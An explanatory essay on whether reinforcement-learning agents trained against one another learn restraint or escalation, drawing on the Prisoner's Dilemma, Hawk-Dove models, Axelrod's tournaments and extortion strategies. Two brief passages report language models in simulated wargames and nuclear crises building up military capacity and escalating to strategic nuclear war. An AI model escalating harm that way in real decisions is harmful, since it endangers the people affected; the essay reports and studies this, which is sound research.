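# Does training AI systems against each other produce restraint or escalation?

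## The question, the games and the training methods

Developers of artificial intelligence often train agents against one another. In self-play, an agent's opponents are current or earlier copies of itself. In population-based training, many different agents play each other, and the pool changes as they learn or as weaker ones drop out. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, credit self-play with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. In a two-player game of Go or chess, one side's win is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to hold back. In trade, traffic and territorial disputes, however, both sides can gain and both can get hurt. The question is whether agents trained in such settings learn to hold back to avoid retaliation, or learn to strike first, exploit whoever lets them and retaliate without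 end.

The answer is not obvious, because the threat of retaliation can deter an attack, but actual retaliation can provoke another. Scholars of international crises have argued over this for decades. Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024), in *What is Escalation?*, trace the argument to two models that the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1976. In the deterrence model, crises get worse when threats lack credibility, so leaders should show resolve. In the spiral model, each show of resolve provokes another, so leaders should compromise. Douglass and colleagues used a record of who did what to whom in 475 crises to estimate whether each kind of action tended to shorten or prolong a crisis, and found support for neither model in its classic form. States are not trained agents, and the length of a crisis is a rough measure of how bad it got. Still, if a century of crises supports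 neither model, we cannot predict what trained agents will do just from knowing that they can retaliate.

### Restraint, escalation and stability

Restraint means forgoing a gain that would come at another agent's expense. The motive can be fear, habit or preference. When an agent holds back because it expects another to retaliate, the restraint is deterrence. Defection is the move in a social dilemma that benefits the agent making it and harms the other. Retaliation is harm that one agent does to another in response to a defection or an attack. Escalation means raising the level of harm or threat, either in response to what another agent does or in anticipation of it. A fishing crew that exceeds its quota has defected. If a rival crew cuts its nets in response, and the first crew then burns the rival's boat, the two have escalated.

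In an arms race, each side increases its capacity for harm because the other is doing so or might. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) measured this kind of buildup in a wargame where language models ran imaginary nations. Every model steadily increased its military capacity, although disarmament was among its options.

Deterrence stability is a state in which no agent gains by attacking first and small shocks do not set off a lasting conflict. The idea comes from nuclear strategy. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the first long account of it, in 1960. When striking first brings an advantage, a state may attack just because it fears that the other is about to, which Schelling called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Acton calls a crisis stable if neither side has, or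 believes it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of that fear. For learning agents, small shocks matter just as much, because many of these agents learn by trying random actions, which are constant small shocks to the others.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of the research uses one small game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod made standard, apply throughout. The first number in each cell is player A's payoff.

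| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting in either case, and B faces the same choice, so two self-interested players get 1 each when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

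In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they add up to 6, 5 or 2, depending on what the players do, so it is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

When the game is repeated, players can show restraint (cooperating when defecting would bring a higher immediate payoff), defect, or retaliate (defecting later in reply). They cannot escalate, because the game has only one harmful move, which a player can make more often but not more harshly. Two agents that keep defecting against each other have therefore failed to cooperate, but they have not escalated.

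*Impartial Combinatorial Games and the Nuclear Escalation Ladder* (2026) analyses a game in which two sides take turns climbing a ladder of N rungs, moving up between one and m rungs at a time. Each wants the other to cross the final threshold, at rung N. The side that moves first is at a disadvantage exactly when N leaves a remainder of 1 on division by m + 1. If m is 2 and the ladder has four rungs, the first side loses against good play, because it moves up one or two rungs, the other side moves to the third, and the first must then cross. With five rungs, the first side has the advantage, because it can climb one rung and leave its opponent with the losing four. Adding intermediate options may therefore make a standoff more or less stable. This casts doubt on the assumption that finer steps are safer, but the arithmetic should not be taken as a guide to policy, because real adversaries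 can also stay put or climb down.

### What repetition changes

If the same two players meet repeatedly and both know which round is the last, they defect in every round, as they would in a single game. They will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. This argument fails if the players don't know which round will be the last. If the game continues with probability d after each round, they can expect 1/(1 − d) rounds in all.

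A strategy is now a rule that turns the history of play into a next move. Four of them recur constantly, and for these four the last round is enough to fix the next move:

| Strategy | First move | After both cooperated | After it cooperated and the other defected | After it defected and the other cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
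| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. Win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov) repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a 1 or 0.

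Grim trigger gives the cleanest test of when the threat of retaliation is enough. Two grim-trigger players who never defect earn 3 in every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − d). A player who defects in the first round gets 5 at once. From then on the other defects forever, and the best available reply is to defect as well, for 1 a round. The expected total is 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is worth keeping up if

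3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, and so d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. Defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so it brings no net gain once the players can expect, on average, at least one more round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician John Nash described this strategy in 1950 and noted that it was an equilibrium. He did so in comments on the first Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the RAND Corporation.

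Milder retaliation sustains cooperation only if future rounds count for more. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect, cooperate while being punished, and defect again, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. That is worth 5/(1 − d²), and steady cooperation is worth more only if d is above 2/3. With grim trigger, no one gains by defecting first when d is above its threshold, which is half of deterrence stability, but a single accidental defection ends cooperation for the rest of the game.

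Always-defect is also an equilibrium with itself, at any d. The folk theorem holds that if the future matters enough, almost any average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided that some pattern of play can produce them and that each player gets more than it could secure alone (here, 1). The threat of retaliation can therefore sustain exploitation as well as fair dealing. Suppose A defects against a cooperating B in every third round and both cooperate in the other two, so that A averages 3.67 and B averages 2. If each answers any departure from this pattern with permanent defection, and d is high enough, B does best to accept it. Repetition makes restraint possible, but the theory does not determine which equilibrium players will reach. That depends on the process that produces their strategies.

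### How agents learn by playing

For trained agents, that process is usually reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) explains the central idea as specifying an agent's goal while leaving open how it should behave. The designer writes a reward function, which turns outcomes into numbers. The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. In most current systems, the policy is stored in the weights of a neural network, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The agent acts and collects rewards, and an algorithm changes the policy to increase the total reward. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less and has the same mathematical role as the continuation probability d.

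Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly. The agent plays a batch of games, and the algorithm adds up the reward that followed each action, then shifts the weights to make actions with better-than-average results more likely. Against an opponent that ignores the past, this pushes the agent towards defection, because defecting earns more in every round. If the opponent retaliates and the total includes enough later rounds, the same procedure can favour cooperation.

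Q-learning keeps a score, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s, and mostly picks the action with the highest score. Now and then it picks at random, to find out what it might be missing. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, give the rule by which it revises a score after each round:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [reward + γ × best Q in the next situation].

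The learning rate α sets how fast new experience displaces old, and γ is the discount factor. In one example, α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, and an agent has just defected after a round of mutual cooperation. Its score for defecting was 20, it earned 5, and the best score in the situation it now faces is 12. The new score for defecting is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (5 + 0.9 × 12) = 19.58. The score fell even though the defection earned the highest payoff in the game, because the agent's prospects afterwards were poor. Retaliation can therefore come to deter a learner that has no concept of a threat.

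Whether Q-learning produces cooperation depends on its settings. Zheng and colleagues describe an early experiment with two Q-learners in a milder Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2, where the grim-trigger threshold is only 1/6. Cooperation was high when the learners retained past experience and gave weight to future rewards, and they sustained it by playing win-stay, lose-shift. With other values of the learning rate α and the discount factor γ, the same algorithm produced partial cooperation or none.

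Learning alongside a second learning agent is also harder than learning in a fixed environment such as a maze, because the best reply to an agent changes as that agent's policy changes. In naive multi-agent reinforcement learning, each agent maximises its own reward and treats the others as part of a fixed environment, even though they are changing too. In opponent shaping, an agent takes into account how its own actions change what the others learn.

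Training methods also differ in which opponents an agent faces. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) describes several. In the oldest form of self-play, the agent plays only against its latest version. In a later form, it plays against randomly chosen older versions so that it keeps the ability to beat them. In the population-based form, many agents learn in parallel and play opponents of similar skill, while the algorithm drops weak performers and adds altered copies of the rest.

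### Three kinds of evidence and the main positions

Some of the evidence comes from models in which individuals do not learn. A researcher writes down a set of fixed strategies, has them play each other, and increases the share of those that score well. The strategies themselves, such as tit-for-tat, do not change. Under the usual rule, a strategy's new share is its old share times its score divided by the population's average score, so a strategy that makes up 20 per cent of a population and scores 3 when the average is 2 rises to 30 per cent. The case for restraint draws mostly on work of this kind. Biologists in the tradition of John Maynard Smith and George Price use models such as the Hawk-Dove game, in which all-out fighters injure each other, to argue that selection can keep escalation in check. Axelrod argued from his Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments that strategies which cooperate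 first and retaliate promptly do well against varied opponents.

Training is different because the agent itself changes. An algorithm adjusts the weights in response to reward, and a strategy that would do well may never turn up because no series of small improvements leads to it. The case for escalation starts from the finding that ordinary reinforcement learners, each pursuing its own reward, often miss the cooperative equilibria that the folk theorem guarantees and settle into mutual defection. Researchers who work on opponent shaping attribute this to the algorithm and argue that agents that account for each other's learning can arrive at reciprocity. Some studies fall between selection and training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes neural networks that learned the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by playing against a public library of some 230 strategies. Those opponents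 did not learn, so the results cannot show what happens when both sides adapt.

Another kind of evidence comes from finished models playing a game they were not trained on. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models chose from a range of options ordered by severity and described in words. They generally escalated through intermediate options, but under deadline pressure GPT-5.2 and Gemini could jump from conventional operations straight to strategic nuclear war. The models may have acquired a disposition to escalate in their earlier training, or the rules, the deadline and the wording of the options may have prompted the behaviour. Of the three kinds of evidence, this one is closest to a real crisis in subject matter, but it bears least directly on what agents learn from training against each other, because no model's weights changed in response to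 its opponent's actions.

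## The case for restraint from evolutionary models of conflict

The case for restraint starts with animals, whose fighting habits come from natural selection. Fights within a species are often mild. In many snake species, males wrestle over mates without using their fangs. Male mule deer crash their antlers together but don't attack when a rival turns away and exposes its side. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why selection had not produced deadlier fighters, since the winner of such a fight leaves more offspring. They looked for a way that restraint could benefit the individual animal, because a habit that benefits individuals can spread even if the species suffers. The accepted answer had been that unrestrained fighting would harm the species.

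In their computer model, two animals take turns to move. Each can use a conventional tactic such as wrestling, use a dangerous one such as biting, or retreat and lose the contest. A dangerous move has a 10 per cent chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which must then retreat. Winning is worth 60 points, a serious injury costs 100 and a scratch costs 2. Animals that escape serious injury also earn up to 20 points if the contest is short. There are five strategies:

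- Mouse never uses dangerous tactics and flees from any animal that does.
- Hawk always uses dangerous tactics, until it is badly hurt or the opponent retreats.
- Bully attacks first, backs down if the opponent hits back, and flees if hit again.
- Retaliator fights conventionally but answers a dangerous move with another.
- Prober-Retaliator does the same, except that it occasionally tries a dangerous move and keeps going if the opponent does not hit back.

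Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing. Each number below is the average score of the strategy on the left against the strategy at the top.

| | Hawk | Bully | Prober-Retaliator | Retaliator | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −19.5 | 74.6 | −18.9 | −18.1 | 80.0 |
| **Bully** | 4.9 | 41.5 | 11.2 | 11.9 | 80.0 |
| **Prober-Retaliator** | −20.1 | 59.4 | 21.9 | 26.9 | 56.7 |
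| **Retaliator** | −22.3 | 57.1 | 23.1 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| **Mouse** | 19.5 | 19.5 | 17.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |

In a population made up almost entirely of hawks, a hawk averages −19.5 and a mouse 19.5, so mice spread. In a population of retaliators, a hawk averages −18.1 and a retaliator 29.0. A mouse also averages 29.0, and no strategy does better. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that retaliators and prober-retaliators would come to dominate. Retaliation makes all-out attack unprofitable, and an animal that retreats unhurt can compete again later.

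Both of those conditions can fail. If a dangerous move causes serious injury 90 per cent of the time, the animal that strikes first usually wins before the other can retaliate, and Hawk becomes stable. This is the first-strike advantage that worried Schelling. Hawk is also stable if retreating is as bad as a serious injury, as it might be for an animal that gets only one chance to mate. Some real animals fight without much restraint. *Single Equalizer Strategy with no Information Transfer for Conflict Escalation* (Engel and Feigel, 2018) describes male bowl and doily spiders, which grapple over access to a female's web until one flees or is severely injured. When the paper treated field data on these fights as a two-player game, both males escalated in 67 per cent of outcomes and one gave way in the rest.

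### Evolutionary stability

Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy that can resist invasion an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. Let u(a, b) be the average payoff to strategy a against strategy b. Then s is an ESS if, for every other strategy m, either

u(s, s) > u(m, s), or u(s, s) = u(m, s) and u(s, m) > u(m, m).

While mutants are rare, almost every opponent plays s, so a mutant that does worse against s than s does against itself dies out. If the mutant does equally well against s, the outcome depends on the rare meetings with mutants, so s is stable only if it does better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium when both players use it, but many Nash equilibria are not ESSs.

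Retaliator narrowly fails this test in the 1973 table. Mice and retaliators each score 29.0 against either strategy, so selection does not stop mice from spreading by chance.

To follow a whole population over time, biologists use the replicator equation, a continuous version of the rule that multiplies each strategy's share by its score relative to the average:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Here xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's average payoff against the current population, and f̄ is the average payoff across the whole population. Zeeman proved in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* that an ESS is always an attractor of this equation, meaning that a population close enough to the ESS moves back towards it.

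### Hawks, doves and retaliators

The Hawk-Dove game is simple enough to solve by hand. Two animals contest a prize worth 2. Two doves share it. A hawk takes all of it from a dove. Two hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning the prize or suffering an injury that costs 4, for an average of (2 − 4)/2 = −1. Kleshnina, Filar and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary games under incompetence*, use these numbers and then add a retaliator, which behaves like a hawk against hawks and like a dove against everyone else:

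| | Hawk | Dove | Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Retaliator** | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Without retaliators, and with a share p of hawks, a hawk averages −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p and a dove averages 1 − p. These are equal when p = 1/2. Doves do better when there are more hawks than that, and hawks do better when there are fewer, so the population settles at half hawks. Selection therefore limits escalation here but does not remove it, since a quarter of all contests are still fights. Everyone averages 0.5, half the average in a population of doves. When the loss from injury is larger than the prize, the share of hawks equals the prize divided by that loss, so a loss of 8 would make a quarter of the population hawks. If the loss were smaller than the prize, everyone would be a hawk.

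Retaliators can do better, provided there are enough of them. In a population of retaliators, a hawk earns −1 and a retaliator earns 1, so hawks cannot invade. However, doves can drift in, because they also earn 1 and nobody punishes them for not fighting. If doves make up a share y of the population and retaliators the rest, a rare hawk earns 2y − (1 − y) = 3y − 1. This exceeds 1 when y is above 2/3, so hawks can then invade.

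Retaliators also cannot invade a population of half hawks and half doves. A rare retaliator averages (−1 + 1)/2 = 0, while the hawks and doves average 0.5. Restraint and chronic fighting are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on the starting point. If a population starts with 10 per cent hawks, 10 per cent doves and 80 per cent retaliators, hawks average −0.7 while the others average at least 0.8, and the hawks die out. If it starts with 10 per cent hawks, 80 per cent doves and 10 per cent retaliators, hawks average 1.4 and spread.

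The half-hawk mixture is the more secure of the two outcomes, since only it is an ESS by the formal definition. Retaliators also do worse than doves whenever hawks are present, because retaliators fight hawks and doves don't. With a share h of hawks, doves get an average payoff of 1 − h and retaliators get 1 − 2h. Each failed invasion by hawks therefore leaves slightly more doves for every retaliator, and enough failed invasions can push the share of doves past the two-thirds mark, unless something replenishes the retaliators.

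The 1973 table contains a second stable state, which does not show up when each strategy is tested alone. In a population of 58 per cent hawks and 42 per cent bullies, both average about 20.4. A mouse would average 19.5, a prober-retaliator 13.6 and a retaliator 11.4, so none of them can invade. In a four-strategy version of the game, Zeeman adjusted the payoffs so that small changes no longer mattered. Retaliator then became a proper attractor, but so did a mixture of hawks and bullies, which he linked to the evolution of pecking orders.

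These calculations assume that any individual is equally likely to meet any other. If individuals mostly meet their neighbours, the starting point may matter less. Patches of restraint and fighting can sit side by side, and the outcome may depend on which way the border between them moves. Durrett (2014), in *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, expects this by analogy with earlier work but lists the case of two competing attractors as an open problem.

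### Small costs, errors and conventions

Because doves and retaliators tie, a small change in payoffs can favor one over the other. If being ready to fight lowers a retaliator's payoff by 0.1 in every contest, doves do better than retaliators in every possible population, retaliators die out, and the half-hawk mixture is the only stable outcome. If instead a dove earns 0.9 against a retaliator, perhaps because the retaliator is slightly aggressive toward it, Retaliator becomes a true ESS and the half-hawk mixture also remains stable.

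Errors can have a similar effect. Kleshnina and colleagues modeled animals that sometimes carry out a different strategy from the one they chose. In their example, would-be retaliators sometimes act as hawks or doves, and the other types also make mistakes. However rare these errors are, doves displace retaliators, and hawks then spread among the doves. If would-be retaliators carry out their strategy less than half the time, an all-hawk population becomes stable. These results depend on the chosen pattern of errors. Each error also affects a whole contest, so the model doesn't cover the chain of retaliation that a single accidental blow can set off.

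Restraint is more stable when contestants can use a visible difference to settle who gives way. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (1989), Maynard Smith described his earlier work with Geoff Parker, which found that prior possession can settle a contest even if it makes the owner no stronger and the prize no more valuable to it. Take the rule "fight if you were here first, otherwise yield". Two animals that follow it never fight, and each averages 1 if it is the owner half the time. A hawk among them averages only 0.5, because it wins against newcomers but has to fight owners. A dove also averages 0.5 and a retaliator 0. No other strategy does as well in this population, so none can slowly drift into it as doves can into a population of retaliators. The opposite rule, under which the newcomer wins, would be equally stable with these payoffs. Under either rule, one animal must still be willing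 to fight, but both can tell which one it is.

### A visible taste for revenge

Once a hawk has attacked, a retaliator would be better off yielding, since fighting brings −1 and yielding brings 0. But being willing to hit back would benefit the retaliator if rivals knew this in advance and left it alone. Economists study this possibility with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992 in *Explaining Reciprocal Behavior in Simple Strategic Games*. In this approach, selection acts on preferences. Preferences determine individuals' actions, actions determine material payoffs, and individuals with higher payoffs pass on their preferences to more of the next generation.

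To illustrate with the Hawk-Dove payoffs, suppose A can either share the prize with B, so that each gets 1, or try to grab it. If A grabs, B can yield, which gives A 2 and B nothing, or fight, which gives each −1. B yields if it is selfish, but fights if it is vengeful, because it would then rather hurt A than avoid the loss.

If A can see which kind of opponent it faces, it grabs from selfish opponents and shares with vengeful ones. In B's position, selfish individuals then earn 0, while vengeful ones earn 1 because they hardly ever have to take revenge. Vengefulness therefore spreads.

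If A cannot see the difference, it has to go by the share v of vengeful individuals in the population. Grabbing earns 2(1 − v) − v = 2 − 3v on average, which is more than the 1 from sharing when v is below 1/3. A then grabs from everyone, and the vengeful earn −1 while the selfish earn 0. When v is above 1/3, A shares with everyone and both kinds earn 1, so revenge brings no advantage, and the vengeful do worse if A occasionally grabs by mistake. Partial visibility can be enough to give the vengeful an advantage. If A recognises B's type with probability q and vengeful individuals are rare, a vengeful B averages q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is positive when q is above one half.

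Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya reached more general results in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). A stable outcome must be efficient if players can see each other's preferences, and must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs if they cannot. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, mutual cooperation can therefore be stable only if players can at least partly see each other's preferences.

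Maynard Smith and Price pointed out that if animals avoid opponents that look reckless, others benefit from faking recklessness, and if most of these displays are fake, opponents benefit from challenging them. They suggested that a signal might survive if it were impossible to fake, and gave the example of male elephants in musth, a periodic state of aggression in which a dark fluid runs down the face and other elephants keep away.

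### From selection to training

The animals in these models inherit their strategies. Zheng and colleagues explain that in many evolutionary models of social behaviour, people copy neighbours who earn more. Reinforcement learning differs from both processes but can follow the same equation, with the probability that a single agent plays Hawk replacing the share of hawks in a population.

The clearest case is a rule called cross-learning, in which an agent makes an action more likely in proportion to the payoff it has just received. Suppose an agent plays Hawk with probability 0.5, receives a payoff of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and uses a step size of 0.1. It raises the probability of Hawk by 0.1 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.04 and lowers the probabilities of the other actions by the same total. Averaged over the actions the agent might take, the change in the probability of action i is the step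 size times xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), which is the replicator equation again. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997 that, as the steps become very small, the agent's path converges to the replicator path over any fixed stretch of time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sets out the theorem.

Larger steps can change the outcome. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) describes the replicator equation as the continuous-time counterpart of multiplicative weights, a learning rule that makes an action more likely as its total payoff rises relative to the others. In rock-paper-scissors, the replicator equation circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. When Garrido-Merchán ran multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1, the agents spiralled away from the equilibrium, and after 2,000 steps one agent's probability of playing Rock had fallen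 from 0.40 to 0.14. An ESS offers some protection. *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016) proves that a version of the rule returns to an ESS after a small disturbance, but only for suitable step sizes.

The policy-gradient methods behind much of modern training resemble the replicator equation less closely. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the standard update for an agent that converts adjustable scores into probabilities, and finds that each score changes by xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), whereas in the replicator equation each probability does. A variant called natural gradient matches the replicator equation exactly. With two actions, the replicator equation changes an action's probability x at a speed proportional to x(1 − x). *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*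 (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) obtains x²(1 − x)² for policy gradient. For the same payoff advantage, the probability of an action rises at 1 per cent with only 4 per cent of its speed at 50 per cent under the replicator equation, and with 0.16 per cent under policy gradient. A policy-gradient agent that has almost stopped retaliating would therefore be very slow to relearn retaliation, even if it had become the better choice.

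Q-learning adds exploration. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) lists the simplifications that turn Q-learning into the replicator equation, including treating time as continuous and letting exploration become very small. Garrido-Merchán gives a different limit for exploration that stays at a fixed level, set by a number called the temperature. This limit contains the replicator term plus a second term that pushes all actions towards equal probability. It is exact only for a variant of Q-learning that updates the scores of all actions at once.

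That second term can destroy restraint. With the Hawk-Dove-Retaliator payoffs in the equation and a temperature of 0.1, an agent that plays against itself can settle at about half Dove and half Retaliator, with Hawk at 0.5 per cent. At 0.2, that resting point no longer exists, and the agent ends up playing Hawk 43 per cent of the time, Dove 51 per cent and Retaliator 6 per cent. This happens because exploration keeps producing hawkish moves, and yielding to them earns a higher payoff than fighting back.

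The outcome of training also depends on the agent's initial policy, just as the outcome of an evolutionary model depends on the population's initial make-up. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores a related idea for language models. Their earlier training gives them dispositions, which reinforcement learning may then amplify in a "rich-get-richer" process.

Garrido-Merchán infers from the Hawk-Dove calculation that self-interested learners competing for a resource will come to play hawk at a rate equal to the ratio of prize to injury cost, and that only a change to the environment will alter that rate. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) tested this directly in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* with 200,000 policy-gradient learners. At every step they paired the agents at random for one round of Hawk-Dove, and each agent then adjusted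 its policy. The average policy settled at the predicted mixture, but most agents became nearly pure hawks or nearly pure doves. A single agent trained against itself instead learned to randomise between the two actions.

The predicted average also depended on random pairing. Bouteiller and colleagues point out that if the same two agents always met, each pair would settle into one hawk and one dove. With a prize of 2 and a loss of 4 from injury, half the agents would be hawks under either arrangement. A quarter of contests would be fights under random pairing and none would be in fixed pairs, where the hawk would take the whole prize every time and the dove would get nothing. The dove cannot respond to what the hawk did last time because these learners have no memory.

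## The case for restraint from Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments

Players who remember earlier rounds can retaliate, and Axelrod's tournaments are the best-known test of which kinds of retaliation score well. In 1979 he invited 14 scientists who had studied the Prisoner's Dilemma to submit programs that would play it repeatedly. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. The program with the most points across all its games won. Under the standard payoffs, two programs that always cooperated with each other would get 600 points each from a game, and two that always defected would get 200 each. According to Tesfatsion's *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (2003), Axelrod ran the tournament five times to reduce the effect of chance. Axelrod's *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*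 (1980) offered the results as a "primer" on how to play the game well.

Tit-for-tat was the simplest entry, and it won with an average of 504 points per game. The eight highest-scoring programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for programs that are never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few rounds. The lowest-scoring of the eight averaged 472 points, while the best of the other programs averaged 401. Because tit-for-tat defects only after the other player has, it never outscored its opponent in any game. A program by Scott Feld outscored 12 of its opponents but finished eleventh, with an average of 328.

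Axelrod then held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from people who had seen the results of the first. The number of rounds now varied at random, so nobody could plan a defection for the last one. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod attributed its success to being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear". It is nice because it never defects first. Retaliation makes it unprofitable to keep defecting against it, and forgiveness lets both sides return to cooperation afterwards. Its clarity lets opponents work out that cooperating is the only way to do well against it.

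He also used the entries from the second tournament to simulate natural selection. Every program started with the same share of a population, and the shares then changed much as they do in the replicator equation. Tit-for-tat soon had the largest share and kept it. A program called Harrington, one of the few high scorers that were not nice, also spread at first by exploiting weaker programs. As those programs died out, its score fell, and it eventually disappeared.

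### Dependence on the opponents

These results depend on which programs people happened to submit. Rapoport, Seale and Colman reanalysed the scores from the first tournament in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015) and pointed out that two lower-ranked programs, by Leslie Downing and James Graaskamp, largely decided the order of the eight nice ones. Axelrod had called such programs "kingmakers".

Forgiveness beat permanent retaliation in this tournament only because of two opponents. Grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, came seventh. Downing's program opened with two defections. Tit-for-tat retaliated for both, then the two programs cooperated for the remaining 197 rounds and got 597 points each. Grim trigger never went back to cooperating with Downing's program and got 207. Against Graaskamp's program, tit-for-tat got 597 points and grim trigger got 307. Against the other 13 opponents,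 grim trigger scored 214 more points in total than tit-for-tat, largely because it never went back to cooperating with the random program.

Rapoport and colleagues also tried a format in which they divided the 15 programs into three groups of five and the group winners played a final. They worked through all 756,756 ways of forming the groups. Tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of these contests, while two other nice programs won 30 and 25 per cent. Those two had an edge because they defected in the last two rounds, which gave them 600 points against tit-for-tat's 595. They could do so only because everyone knew how long the game would last. All eight nice programs together won 99.7 per cent of the contests. The reanalysis therefore weakens the claim that tit-for-tat is the best strategy, but still supports the advice not to defect first.

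Tit-for-tat did not always win later tournaments either. In 2004, an anniversary tournament attracted 223 entries, and a team from the University of Southampton took the top three places. The team had entered about 60 programs that recognised one another by a fixed sequence of opening moves. Most of them then defected against outsiders but let a chosen few teammates exploit them, which gave those few enough points to win.

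### Extortion

In 2012 William Press, a computer scientist, and Freeman Dyson, a physicist, discovered that a player can use conditional cooperation to take an unequal share. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, they proved that a player who looks only at the previous round can fix a linear relationship between the two players' long-run average payoffs. The other player cannot change this relationship. An extortion strategy fixes

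own payoff − 1 = k × (other's payoff − 1),

where k is greater than 1. Mutual defection pays 1, so the extortioner gets k times as much as the other player of whatever the two gain above that.

For k = 3, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only the extortioner did and 7/26 after only the other player did. It never cooperates after both defected. Suppose the other player always cooperates, and let c be the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates. In the long run,

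c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c),

which gives c = 7/11. In every 11 rounds, the other player on average gets 3 points seven times and nothing four times, which comes to 21/11 = 1.91 per round. The extortioner gets 3 points seven times and 5 points four times, or 41/11 = 3.73. Its gain above 1 is 2.73, three times the other's 0.91. The relationship also holds if the other player cooperates less:

| How often the other player cooperates | Extortioner's average | Other player's average |
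|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The extortioner's opponent does best by always cooperating, although this benefits the extortioner three times as much. A learning agent that just pursues its own reward can end up being exploited this way. Under the folk theorem, threats can sustain exploitation, and an extortion strategy lets one player achieve this.

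Against an extortionate strategy, tit-for-tat ends up in permanent mutual defection, because it keeps the two players' averages equal over a long game and the formula allows equal payoffs only if both are 1. It earns 0.91 points per round less than it would by always cooperating. People often seem unwilling to accept such a loss. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the participants knew that they faced a computer and the game was long enough, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

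Extortion does much worse in a population, because extortioners also meet one another. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, point out that two extortioners average only 1 per round. Sooner or later both defect in the same round, and after that neither cooperates again. In a population of extortioners with k = 3, a rare unconditional cooperator therefore gets 1.91 per round while the extortioners around it get 1. When cooperators are common, extortioners do better, with 3.73 against 3. As in the Hawk-Dove game, each type does better when it is rare, so a population of only these two types settles at 4/9 extortioners, and everyone averages 2.52.

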